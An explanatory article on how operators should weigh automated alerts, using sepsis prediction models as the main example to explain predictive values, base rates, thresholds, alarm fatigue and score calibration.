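# Human oversight of automated alerts: how much an operator should rely on a score

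## From a score to an alert to a human decision

An alerting system computes a score from data and warns a person when the score reaches a set threshold. The score indicates how likely or how serious a hazard is, such as a fire, a failing engine, an intruder in a computer network or a patient about to become gravely ill. The operator is the person who receives the warning and decides what to do, such as a nurse, pilot, air traffic controller or security analyst. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe two-state alerts of this kind as the most widely used decision aid, with examples in flight decks, industrial control rooms, vehicles and medical equipment.

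Almost every such system warns of some hazards that do not exist and misses some that do, so an operator can neither obey every alert nor assume that silence means there is no hazard. How much weight to give an alert or a silence depends on the detector, how common the hazard is, and what the operator can find out independently.

### One patient, from data to decision

Sepsis detection illustrates each step from score to alert to human decision. Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, cite estimates of about 49 million cases and 11 million deaths a year worldwide. Fluids and antibiotics work better the earlier they start, but sepsis takes many forms and is hard to spot. In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health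 switched on a system called COMPOSER to find it sooner.

Suppose a patient comes to one of these departments with a fever. Every hour, software collects the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and current medicines. A neural network, a statistical model fitted to the records of past patients, uses these to calculate a score, the estimated risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If a record looks too unlike past cases for a sound estimate, the model marks it "indeterminate". *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) introduced this feature to reduce false alarms caused by missing or erroneous data and unfamiliar patients. For everyone else, the software compares the score with a threshold, which the San Diego team set at the level expected to catch 80% of sepsis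 cases. If the score is above the threshold, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees a notice showing the main measurements behind the score.

The nurse then picks one of three replies: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or tests already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. The third reply lets the nurse message the doctor from inside the alert. The team sent the alerts to nurses because nurses open charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time. Over the first five months, the system produced about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. Nurses chose to notify the doctor for more than half of the alerts and closed about 6% without replying.

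The absence of an alert is harder to interpret than an alert. The patient may have a low score, the model may have classified the record as indeterminate, nobody may have opened the chart, or an earlier reply may have muted the alert. The reply "no infection suspected" mutes it for eight hours, and the other two replies mute it for twelve. Several of these cases look the same to the nurse.

Other hospitals follow the same steps with different numbers. The most widespread example is version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's count of 731 hospitals using it in August 2025. The model produces a new score from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes, and each health system chooses its own threshold.

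### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Each hospital stay has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the patient developed sepsis and whether the system gave an alert. The counts below, scaled to 1,000 stays and rounded, come from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). In that study, Epic's model ran at three Boston-area hospitals with a threshold of 25, and staff could not see the scores.

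| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 hits | 120 false alarms |
| No alert | 13 misses | 847 correct silences |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the hazard is present, here 33 in 1,000, or 3.3%. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that trigger an alert, 20 of 33, or about 61%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that trigger no alert, 847 of 967, or about 88%; the other 12% is the false-alarm rate.

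Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, so a designer who knows how each case turned out can compute them, but a nurse at the bedside knows only which row the patient is in. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that point to a real hazard, here 20 of 140, or one in seven. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silent cases that are harmless, here 847 of 860, or 98.5%. Bayes's theorem gives PPV and NPV from sensitivity, specificity and the base rate. All of these figures also depend on what counts as a case. The table counts whole hospital stays, but a model that runs every fifteen minutes can produce dozens of scores in one stay, and treating each score as a separate case gives different results.

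Lowering the threshold yields more hits and more false alarms from the same scores. Discrimination, which does not depend on the threshold, is how well the score ranks real hazards above harmless cases. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For sepsis, this is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0.9 means that the score ranks 90% of such pairs correctly. Researchers often report this figure first, but the review *Transforming sepsis management* points out that a hospital also needs to know sensitivity and PPV at the threshold it will use.

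A score is well calibrated if, when read as a probability, it matches how often the hazard occurs among cases with that score. If 100 patients each have a score of 20%, about 20 of them should turn out to have sepsis. Good discrimination does not guarantee calibration, since halving every well-calibrated score would make the scores too low without changing how they rank patients. Epic's score looks like a percentage, but Tuttle and colleagues caution that it is not an absolute probability. Their counts support this, since only one in seven stays in which the score reached 25 or more involved sepsis.

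### Depending on alerts and depending on silence

Operators can respond to an alerting system with compliance, the tendency to act when an alert comes, and with reliance on silence, the tendency to take no precautions when there is no alert. Research on warnings calls the second tendency "reliance". A compliant nurse drops other work and goes to the patient when an alert comes. A nurse who relies on silence spends time with other patients and expects an alert if something goes wrong. Douer and Meyer describe the two tendencies as somewhat independent, with different factors affecting each.

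Over-reliance means depending on alerts, or on their absence, more than their accuracy justifies, and under-reliance means depending on them less. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding from noisy evidence, provides a precise way to define how much reliance is justified. It treats the operator as a second detector who has separate evidence, such as how the patient looks and speaks, and acts when that evidence exceeds a cutoff. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) works through a case in which the operator and the system are equally good detectors, a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and half of all cases are real hazards. On the paper's scale, the operator's evidence averages −0.5 for harmless cases and +0.5 for real hazards, with a standard deviation of 1.

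- Working alone, the operator does best by acting on anything above −0.69.
- After an alert the best cutoff falls to −1.32, so weaker evidence is enough.
- After silence it rises to 0.31, so the operator should want stronger evidence.

A patient at zero on this scale warrants action only if the system raises an alert. The example assumes that the operator and the system use unrelated evidence. In a hospital, the nurse and the system use the same temperature and blood pressure readings, so an alert adds less to what the nurse already knows and should move the cutoff less.

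Consider an operator who ignores alerts, keeping the cutoff at −0.69 when one comes, but raises it to 0.94 when there is no alert. This operator relies too little on alerts and too much on their absence, yet the distance between the two cutoffs is 1.63, the same as for the ideal operator. Meyer and Kuchar measure trust by that distance relative to its ideal value, so this operator would appear perfectly calibrated even though both cutoffs are wrong.

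In a hospital, a nurse who has seen many false alarms might start dismissing alerts unread, yet still take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is fine. Across the 1,000 stays above, that nurse would dismiss alerts for 20 patients with sepsis and assume another 13 were fine because no alert appeared. The NPV of 98.5% is less reassuring than it sounds because 96.7% of all the patients didn't have sepsis, and the absence of an alert lowered the risk only from 3.3% to 1.5%.

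Telling this nurse to trust the system more might get the alerts answered, but it might also lead the nurse to check patients without alerts even less often. Telling the nurse to trust it less could have the opposite effects. Neither instruction specifies whether it applies to an alert or to the absence of one, or what the nurse should do. "When an alert comes, examine the patient; when none comes, keep to the normal rounds" would be easier to follow. The instruction needs to include the action because a one-in-seven chance of sepsis is ample reason to examine a patient but, on its own, a weak reason to start a drug.

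Surveys can also conflate the two tendencies. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* sorted 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, into those who tended to over-trust AI (27%), those with balanced trust (41%) and those who resisted it (32%). The survey measured their intention to override alerts, which concerns compliance. A nurse in the resistant group could still rely heavily on the absence of alerts, and the survey would not detect it.

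In Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, an operator who trusts a weak system too much can do worse than with no system at all, and one who trusts a strong system too little does worse than the system would alone. The operator and system together outperform the better of the two only when the operator's trust falls within a limited range.

### Where the ideas come from

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, supplied the four outcomes and the idea of the threshold as a trade-off between two kinds of error. It did not account for boredom or fading skill, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge addressed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a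 display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse was over-reliance, and disuse was neglect, which they attributed mostly to false alarms, often because designers ignored the base rate when they set the balance between false alarms and misses. Abuse was designers and managers automating a job without regard for the effect on the people still doing it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, paired disuse with under-use and misuse with over-reliance, still on a single scale from too little to too much. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated compliance from reliance, which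 made it possible to describe an operator who shows too much of one and too little of the other.

### Degrees of human oversight

Organisations also choose which cases a person reviews. The person may review every case, only those with an alert, only those where the system's output is uncertain, or a sample afterwards.

When the operator examines every case, the system serves as an adviser. In a laboratory task by Douer and Meyer, students playing factory inspectors judged every item by the length of a rectangle on a screen, while a red or green square showed the system's classification. This arrangement requires the most work from the operator, and it does not guarantee that the operator contributes much. Douer and Meyer measure the human share as the fraction of uncertainty about the operator's decisions that remains once the system's output is known. The share is 100% if the decisions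 are independent of the output and 0% if the output fully determines them. In theory, the share is 12% for an operator who detects hazards much less well than the system and makes the best possible use of it, and 87% if their abilities are reversed.

The San Diego nurses work under the second arrangement. In the 1,000 Boston stays, it would require 140 reviews instead of 1,000, but the 13 missed cases would get no extra review, and only ordinary care could catch them.

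Another way to reduce the work is to review only the uncertain cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to the San Diego system that sent an alert at once for scores above 0.75 and none for scores below 0.5. For scores in between, a language model first searched the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it. A hospital could send these cases to a doctor instead. Either way, the second check can't catch a confident mistake, such as a score of 0.2 for a septic patient, because only the middle scores reach it.

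Reviewing alerts afterwards is too late to help the patient concerned, but it can improve the system for later patients. Two of the clinicians on that project reviewed the records of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 had shown grounds for suspecting a bacterial infection at the time of the alert. Many of those alerts were therefore worth a doctor's attention even though the patient did not have sepsis. But reviewing only alerts cannot reveal the cases the system missed, so the sample must also include records of patients who triggered no alert.

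Hospitals can combine these arrangements. In San Diego, physicians reviewed the system's output in real time during a silent trial, before nurses saw any alerts, and Boussina and colleagues adjusted the algorithm in response. Once the system was live, nurses handled the alerts, and the team recalculated sensitivity and PPV every two weeks to check that the system was still working.

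## How the threshold and the base rate decide what an alert is worth

For PPV and NPV, Bayes's theorem amounts to counting cases. Call the base rate *b*. Hazards make up a share *b* of all cases, and the system raises an alert for a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. The other 1 − *b* are harmless, and the system raises an alert for a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives

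PPV = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

and the same count for the silent cases gives

NPV = (specificity × (1 − *b*)) / (specificity × (1 − *b*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *b*)

Suppose a hospital monitors 10,000 patients, of whom 3%, or 300, have the hazard, and can choose between two thresholds on the same score.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
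| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 180 | 120 |
| False alerts | 970 | 291 |
| Misses | 120 | 180 |
| PPV | 16% | 29% |
| NPV | 98.6% | 98.1% |

Raising the threshold nearly doubles the PPV but adds 60 missed patients. The NPV hardly changes, because 97% of the patients are harmless cases.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. An alert multiplies the odds of a hazard by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). This factor is 6 at the lower threshold and about 13 at the higher one. The odds before any alert are 300 to 9,700, or 1 to 32. An alert at the lower threshold raises them to about 1 to 5, and one at the higher threshold to about 1 to 2.4.

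### When the hazard is rarer

If the hospital applies the lower threshold to a group in which only 0.3% have the hazard, 30 of the 10,000 patients have it and the system catches 18 of them. It also raises 997 false alarms, so the PPV is 1.8%. An alert still multiplies the odds by 6, but the odds now start at 1 to 332. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate must be about the base rate times the sensitivity. With 60% sensitivity, that means a specificity of 98.1% at a base rate of 3%, and 99.8% at 0.3%.

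*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies this reasoning to cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings. The problem can be extreme in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Suppose a screening program there kept 99% of the real alerts and discarded 99% of the rest. Out of a million alerts, it would keep 99 real ones and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one in a hundred alerts reaching analysts would be real.

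The base rate also depends on what the evaluator counts and how they define the hazard. Tuttle and colleagues' PPV of one in seven at the Boston-area hospitals was for whole stays. When they assessed each hourly prediction by whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, which is much rarer than sepsis at some point in a stay, the PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested one locally trained model in a health system in the north-eastern United States and found that the model's PPV varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

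A higher base rate does not guarantee a higher PPV when the threshold stays the same. Tuttle and colleagues split their patients by age. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and 7.0% of stays by patients over 69, yet the PPV was 23% for the younger group and 14% for the older one. Older patients often had high scores without having sepsis. At the same threshold of 25, false alarms occurred in 32% of their stays without sepsis, compared with 0.8% for the younger patients, which more than cancelled the effect of the tenfold difference in base rate.

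### The ROC curve

The ROC curve plots a detector's sensitivity on the vertical axis against its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, for every threshold. The area under the curve is the AUROC. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score and there are no alerts. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged hazard moves the curve up and each newly flagged harmless case moves it to the right. The two settings in the example are points on such a curve, one at 3% false alarms and 40% sensitivity, the other at 10% false alarms and 60% sensitivity.

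Moving the threshold only moves the operator along the curve, so reducing misses and false alarms at once requires a better detector, whose curve lies higher. In the standard model of signal detection theory, scores for hazards and for harmless cases form two overlapping bell curves. The two settings above fit a detector whose bell curves peak about 1.6 standard deviations apart. If better data or a better model widened that gap to 2.5, the hospital could still catch 180 of the 300 patients, but with about 120 false alarms instead of 970, giving a PPV of 60%.

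The base rate appears on neither axis of the ROC curve, so the same curve can describe a detector whose alerts are very useful in one ward and almost useless in another. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) raises another weakness of the area under the curve when it is used for alarms in industrial plants. The area sums over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. A control room that can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs to know the sensitivity at that rate, not at 30%.

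### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose the probability that a case is a hazard is *p*. Let C_miss be the extra harm of missing a hazard compared with catching it, and C_FA the extra harm of a false alarm compared with correct silence. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and giving an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA. The alert is the cheaper choice when

*p* ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

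*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a cancer that is four times as harmful to miss as an unnecessary invasive procedure is to perform. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, instead start with the number of biopsies a doctor would accept. In their example, a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. Applying these thresholds to a score only works if the score is an accurate probability, and many scores are not.

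Signal detection theory has an equivalent rule that does not need the score to be a probability. It looks at the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a given piece of evidence occurs with a hazard than without one. The system should give an alert when this ratio is at least

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (C_FA / C_miss)

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, call a detector with a low criterion liberal, since it errs towards false alarms, and one with a high criterion conservative. If misses are nine times as bad as false alarms, the criterion is 3.6 at a base rate of 3% and 37 at 0.3%. When a hazard is ten times rarer, an alert needs about ten times stronger evidence, though the probability threshold stays at 10%. A hospital that moves a system to a lower-risk ward therefore needs either a score that accounts for the new base rate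 or a higher cutoff on the old score.

Often the practical question is which of a few settings to use, or whether to use the system at all. Decision curve analysis answers it with a measure called net benefit. For *n* cases and a probability threshold *t*,

net benefit = (true alerts / *n*) − (false alerts / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The last factor converts false alarms into an equivalent number of hits. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel one hit. Vickers and colleagues compare the factor to an exchange rate, with hits as income and false alarms as spending in another currency. The table gives the net benefit for the 10,000 patients, in hits.

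| Harm of a miss relative to a false alarm | 49 times | 19 times | 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent probability threshold | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Examine everyone | 102 | −211 | −778 |
| Lower threshold | 160 | 129 | 72 |
| Higher threshold | 114 | 105 | 88 |
| Examine no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower threshold finds 60 more patients but also produces 679 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra patient. It is the better setting if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than about 73 times as bad, the hospital would be better off examining everyone, and if a miss is less than about 2.4 times as bad, the hospital would be better off ignoring both kinds of alert.

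People disagree about these ratios for good reasons. Vickers and colleagues contrast a younger patient with school-age children, who wants any lethal cancer found, with a patient who dislikes invasive procedures. They therefore recommend computing net benefit over the whole range of thresholds that reasonable doctors or patients might hold, and adopting a model that is best across that range. In the example, neither setting is best across the whole range from 5% to 10%, so the hospital would have to decide how bad a miss is before choosing between them.

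### Setting the threshold by target sensitivity

Many organisations decide what share of hazards they want to catch, as the San Diego team did with its 80%, to avoid judging how bad a miss is. Wong and colleagues set the Epic model to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four US health systems. OHSU is Oregon Health & Science University. The base rates leave out patients the study excluded.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
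|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The score needed ranged from 14 to 37, even though each site had tuned the model on its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best discrimination and the fewest false alarms per stay without sepsis, but OHSU's alerts were more often right because sepsis was over three times as common there.

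A target sensitivity fixes the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate. At 60% sensitivity, the false-alarm rate at Michigan was about four times that at MetroHealth, and someone weighing the harm of missed cases against that of false alarms might well have chosen a different sensitivity for each hospital. The target also needs a time frame. The 60% was the share of septic stays with an alert at any point before sepsis began. When Wong and colleagues checked each individual score against the following four hours, sensitivity was between 25% and 44%, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each one that sepsis followed.

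### Setting the threshold by alert budget

An organisation can also start from the time its staff have. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the 1,150 alerts at the lower threshold take about 96 hours and the 411 at the higher one about 34. At the higher threshold, staff find one patient for every 17 minutes of checking. Finding each extra patient at the lower threshold takes about an hour, because only 8% of the additional alerts are real. Whether that is too long depends on what else the nurses would do with the time.

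To turn a false-alarm budget into a threshold, a designer needs to know how often the system makes a decision. In Blakely's plant study, a detector checked the readings every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% meant about three false alarms a day, and 1% meant about 29. One of the neural networks in the study produced about one score for every 20 from the other detectors. At 0.1%, it would raise a false alarm about once a week, so two detectors with the same false-alarm rate can create very different workloads for a control room.

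A budget does not guarantee how much the system will catch. Blakely tested 11 detectors against the same simulated attacks on two processes, a simulated chemical plant and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. One attack was an artificial oscillation in flow. At the 0.1% limit, the best classical statistical detector on each process flagged every reading during that attack on the simulated plant, but 6% on the sodium loop. The two processes also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause of the drop, but a plant's managers could not have predicted it from the simulator.

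A limit on the false alarm rate that looks strict can still allow an intolerable number of false alarms when a system decides many times a minute. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, designed a warning for drivers at blind junctions. Microphones on the car's roof pick up the engine and tyre noise of a vehicle still hidden behind a building, and software estimates the risk from short windows of sound. They set the threshold so that no more than 1%, 2% or 5% of the windows without a hazard would trigger an alarm. On the test recordings, these limits produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour.

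The calibrated probabilities behind these alarms were fairly accurate, differing from the observed frequency of hazards by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for the raw score. But calibration does not limit the number of alarms, which depends on how many harmless windows the system evaluates and how many of them cross the threshold. At the 2% limit, the system detected 88% of the hidden vehicles, on average 1.7 seconds before they came into view. Raising the limit to 5% increased detection to 93% but added 155 false alarms an hour.

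The hourly figures are rough because the recordings contained only about six minutes (0.103 hours) of sound without a hazard. A single alarm in that time counts as 9.7 an hour, and the three rates come from counts of 6, 11 and 27 alarms. For the 2% limit, the 95% interval runs from 19 to 214 alarms an hour. Even 19 an hour would be one every three minutes, which is too many for most drivers. These recordings were also made in a stationary car. In recordings from a moving car, the system with the 2% limit caught only 29% of the hidden vehicles.

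More data would narrow that interval, but when conditions change, a threshold can still produce more or fewer false alerts than intended. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) uses one set of data to choose thresholds that yield half, one or two false alerts per financial security per year, then applies them unchanged to another set. The number of false alerts in the second set may differ from the target because the scores in the two sets have different distributions.

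A team can also be overloaded when its average workload is manageable. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* (2026) simulated what share of incoming events people would have to review for fraud. On one dataset the average was 46%, within the capacity of a team able to review half of all events. But the share exceeded half in 41% of the simulated periods, and in the worst 5% every event needed review. These figures leave out queues and shifts, so the backlog from a bad period would add to the workload. A hospital with 34 hours of alerts a month would likewise want to know how many of them arrive on the same night.

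### Why thresholds end up low

Wickens and Colcombe observe in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers typically set thresholds low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. If that assumption holds, the cost formula also gives a low threshold. For example, if a missed collision is 99 times as bad as a needless warning, the right threshold is a 1% chance of collision, and most of the system's alerts may be false. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of alarms may be false.

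The formula, however, assumes that the operator responds to alerts the same way at every threshold. Suppose the nurses in the example answer every alert at the higher threshold and reach 120 patients. At the lower threshold the system flags 180, but if the additional false alarms lead the nurses to answer only 60% of alerts, true and false alike, they reach 108. The lower threshold reaches more patients only if the nurses answer more than two thirds of its alerts.

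In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith build this effect into the calculation. They use the version of the formula common in weather forecasting, which divides the cost of protective action by the loss it would prevent. For Aesop's fable, they estimate that an hour of the villagers' time is worth $60 and the sheep at risk are worth $600. The shepherd boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though up to 90% of his warnings might be false, but in the fable the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

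In the model, more people act on a warning when the threshold for issuing it is higher. If acting costs 1% of the loss, the ordinary formula gives a threshold of 1%. With a mildly intolerant public, about 40% of people would act on warnings issued at that threshold, compared with about 79% at a threshold of 30%. The best threshold is then around 30%, which cuts the expected cost by more than half.

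That large gain depends on high-probability forecasts being nearly as common as low ones. Roulston and Smith find a gain of less than 5% when events are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms. Such users act only on near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come, so no threshold can help them much. Roulston and Smith also assumed a convenient curve for the link between threshold and response, and they describe the real relationship as poorly understood. The 30% therefore illustrates how far the best threshold can move and is not a value to adopt.

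Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the detector and the operator as two sources of partly overlapping evidence. They concluded that the threshold that best balances hits and false alarms for the detector alone is not the best one for the detector and operator together. They argued that designers could gain a lot by setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

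Wickens and Colcombe, by contrast, found better performance with a lower threshold. Student pilots steered a cursor, to simulate flying, while an imperfect alert helped them watch for aircraft on a collision course. With a neutral threshold, the basic two-state alert caught 36 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it caught 42 and gave 16. The pilots complied less with the lower-threshold alert, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. But 46 of the 80 aircraft in each test condition were real conflicts, so lowering the threshold reduced the PPV only from 78% to 72%. At a base rate of 3%, the lower-threshold alert would have a PPV of about 6%. The result is good evidence for low thresholds where hazards are common, but weak evidence about their value on a ward or a motorway.

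Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, analysed when operators could set the threshold themselves and concluded that they often cannot find the right setting. They react strongly to false alarms and have trouble collecting the information they would need. A nurse who followed 100 patients in the example would meet about three with the hazard. Raising the threshold would reduce the number caught from 1.8 to 1.2 on average, a difference too small to notice, while false alarms would fall from about ten to three.

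## What calibration adds, and how it fails when a score moves

A threshold of 10% reflects a hospital's judgement about costs only if about one in ten patients with a score of 10% has the hazard. To check this, an evaluator can group past cases with known outcomes by score and compare each group's score with its observed frequency, which is the share of the group that had the hazard. The table shows this comparison for 10,000 invented patients, 300 of whom have the hazard.

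| Displayed score | Patients | With the hazard | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 70 | 5% |
| 40% | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 70% | 200 | 70 | 35% |

A reliability diagram shows each group as a point, with the displayed score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If a score is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. These four points lie below it, on a line half as steep, because the score is twice the true risk at every level. Other scores are too high in one range and too low in another. *Perioperative risk scores* describes models whose predictions are too extreme. They may predict a risk near 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the outcome, and near 0% for a group in which 25% do. The average prediction of such a model can still match the overall rate of the outcome.

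The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.80 × 1 + 0.14 × 5 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.02 × 35, or 3 percentage points (0.03). It is low because four fifths of the patients are in the bottom group, where the gap is one point, but the gap is 35 points for the 200 patients with the highest scores.

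The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the hazard was present and 0 if it was not. A patient with a score of 40% adds 0.36 if the hazard is present (0.6 squared) and 0.16 if it is absent. A lower Brier score is better, and good calibration and good discrimination both reduce it. The next table compares the displayed scores with two alternatives for the same patients.

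| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed scores | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.0300 |
| Displayed scores, halved | 0.81 | 0 | 0.0255 |
| 3% for every patient | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0291 |

Halving the scores makes them perfectly calibrated and leaves the ranking unchanged. A score of 3% for every patient is also perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding whom to examine. The displayed scores rank patients far better than this uniform 3%, but their Brier score is slightly worse.

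Ranking and calibration also diverge in real data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluated version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, using three definitions of sepsis. The model ranked patients best under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, with an AUROC of 0.94, but its calibration was worst under that definition, with an ECE of 0.07. Under Sepsis-3, the research definition on which the hospitals had trained it, the AUROC was 0.89 and the ECE 0.05. Sepsis-3 cases made up 2.9% of encounters, so by the calculation above, giving everyone a score of zero would have produced a lower ECE of 0.029.

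In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) called calibration the Achilles heel of predictive analytics. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

### What a wrong scale does to the threshold

Suppose a hospital considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The cost formula then gives a threshold of 5% risk for acting. If the displayed risk is twice the true risk, staff who act at a displayed 5% are acting at a true 2.5%, which would be the right threshold if a miss were 39 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital didn't choose that ratio, and staff can't tell from the screen that they are applying it.

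Suppose the hospital sets the alert threshold for the invented patients at 10%, which is appropriate if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Correct scores would trigger alerts for the 600 patients in the top two groups. The doubled scores also trigger alerts for the next 1,400, of whom 70 have the hazard and 1,330 do not. That is 19 false alarms for each extra hit, when the hospital was willing to accept nine. If the score instead showed half the true risk, staff would not act until the true risk reached 20%.

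A hospital can use a score without calibrating it by choosing a cutoff from its own counts of hits and false alarms. This works as long as the relation between score and risk stays the same. Calibration matters more when someone reads the score as a probability, sets the cutoff by weighing the harm of missed cases against the harm of false alarms, or borrows a cutoff from another hospital.

### Recalibration and its limits

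Recalibration replaces each score with a new estimate of risk based on recent local cases. Logistic scaling does this with the log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), by fitting two numbers, *a* and *b*:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

Changing *a* multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Setting *a* = −0.69 and *b* = 1 halves the odds, so a score of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 5.3% (1 to 18). Changing *b* corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so 90% (9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 10% becomes 25%.

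A correction that uses only two numbers cannot fix every shape of error. Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. Suppose three groups of 100 patients have scores of 10%, 20% and 30%, and 4, 12 and 8 of them turn out to have the hazard. The third group has a higher score than the second but a lower frequency, which conflicts with the assumption, so the method merges the two and gives both their combined frequency of 10%. The new scores are 4%, 10% and 10%. Because the method is so flexible, it follows chance variation when there are few cases.

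Neither method normally changes which of two patients ranks higher, though isotonic regression can produce ties, so recalibration cannot fix a score that ranks patients badly. Lichtner (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, applied a neural network built on US intensive-care records to 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. After isotonic regression, the Brier score was between 0.04 and 0.09, depending on the evaluation method, which Lichtner considers reasonable calibration. But at a threshold that caught 80% of cases, the model would still have produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, compared with 0.25 in the US data.

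Recalibrating on all patients together can also leave errors in subgroups. Suppose a score of 20% corresponds to a true risk of 30% in younger patients and 10% in older ones. If the two groups are equally large, the errors cancel out and the score looks perfectly calibrated on the reliability diagram. The Boston-area alerts were likewise right more often for patients under 34 than for those over 69. A hospital can recalibrate each group separately if it has enough cases, but these are hard to collect when the hazard is rare.

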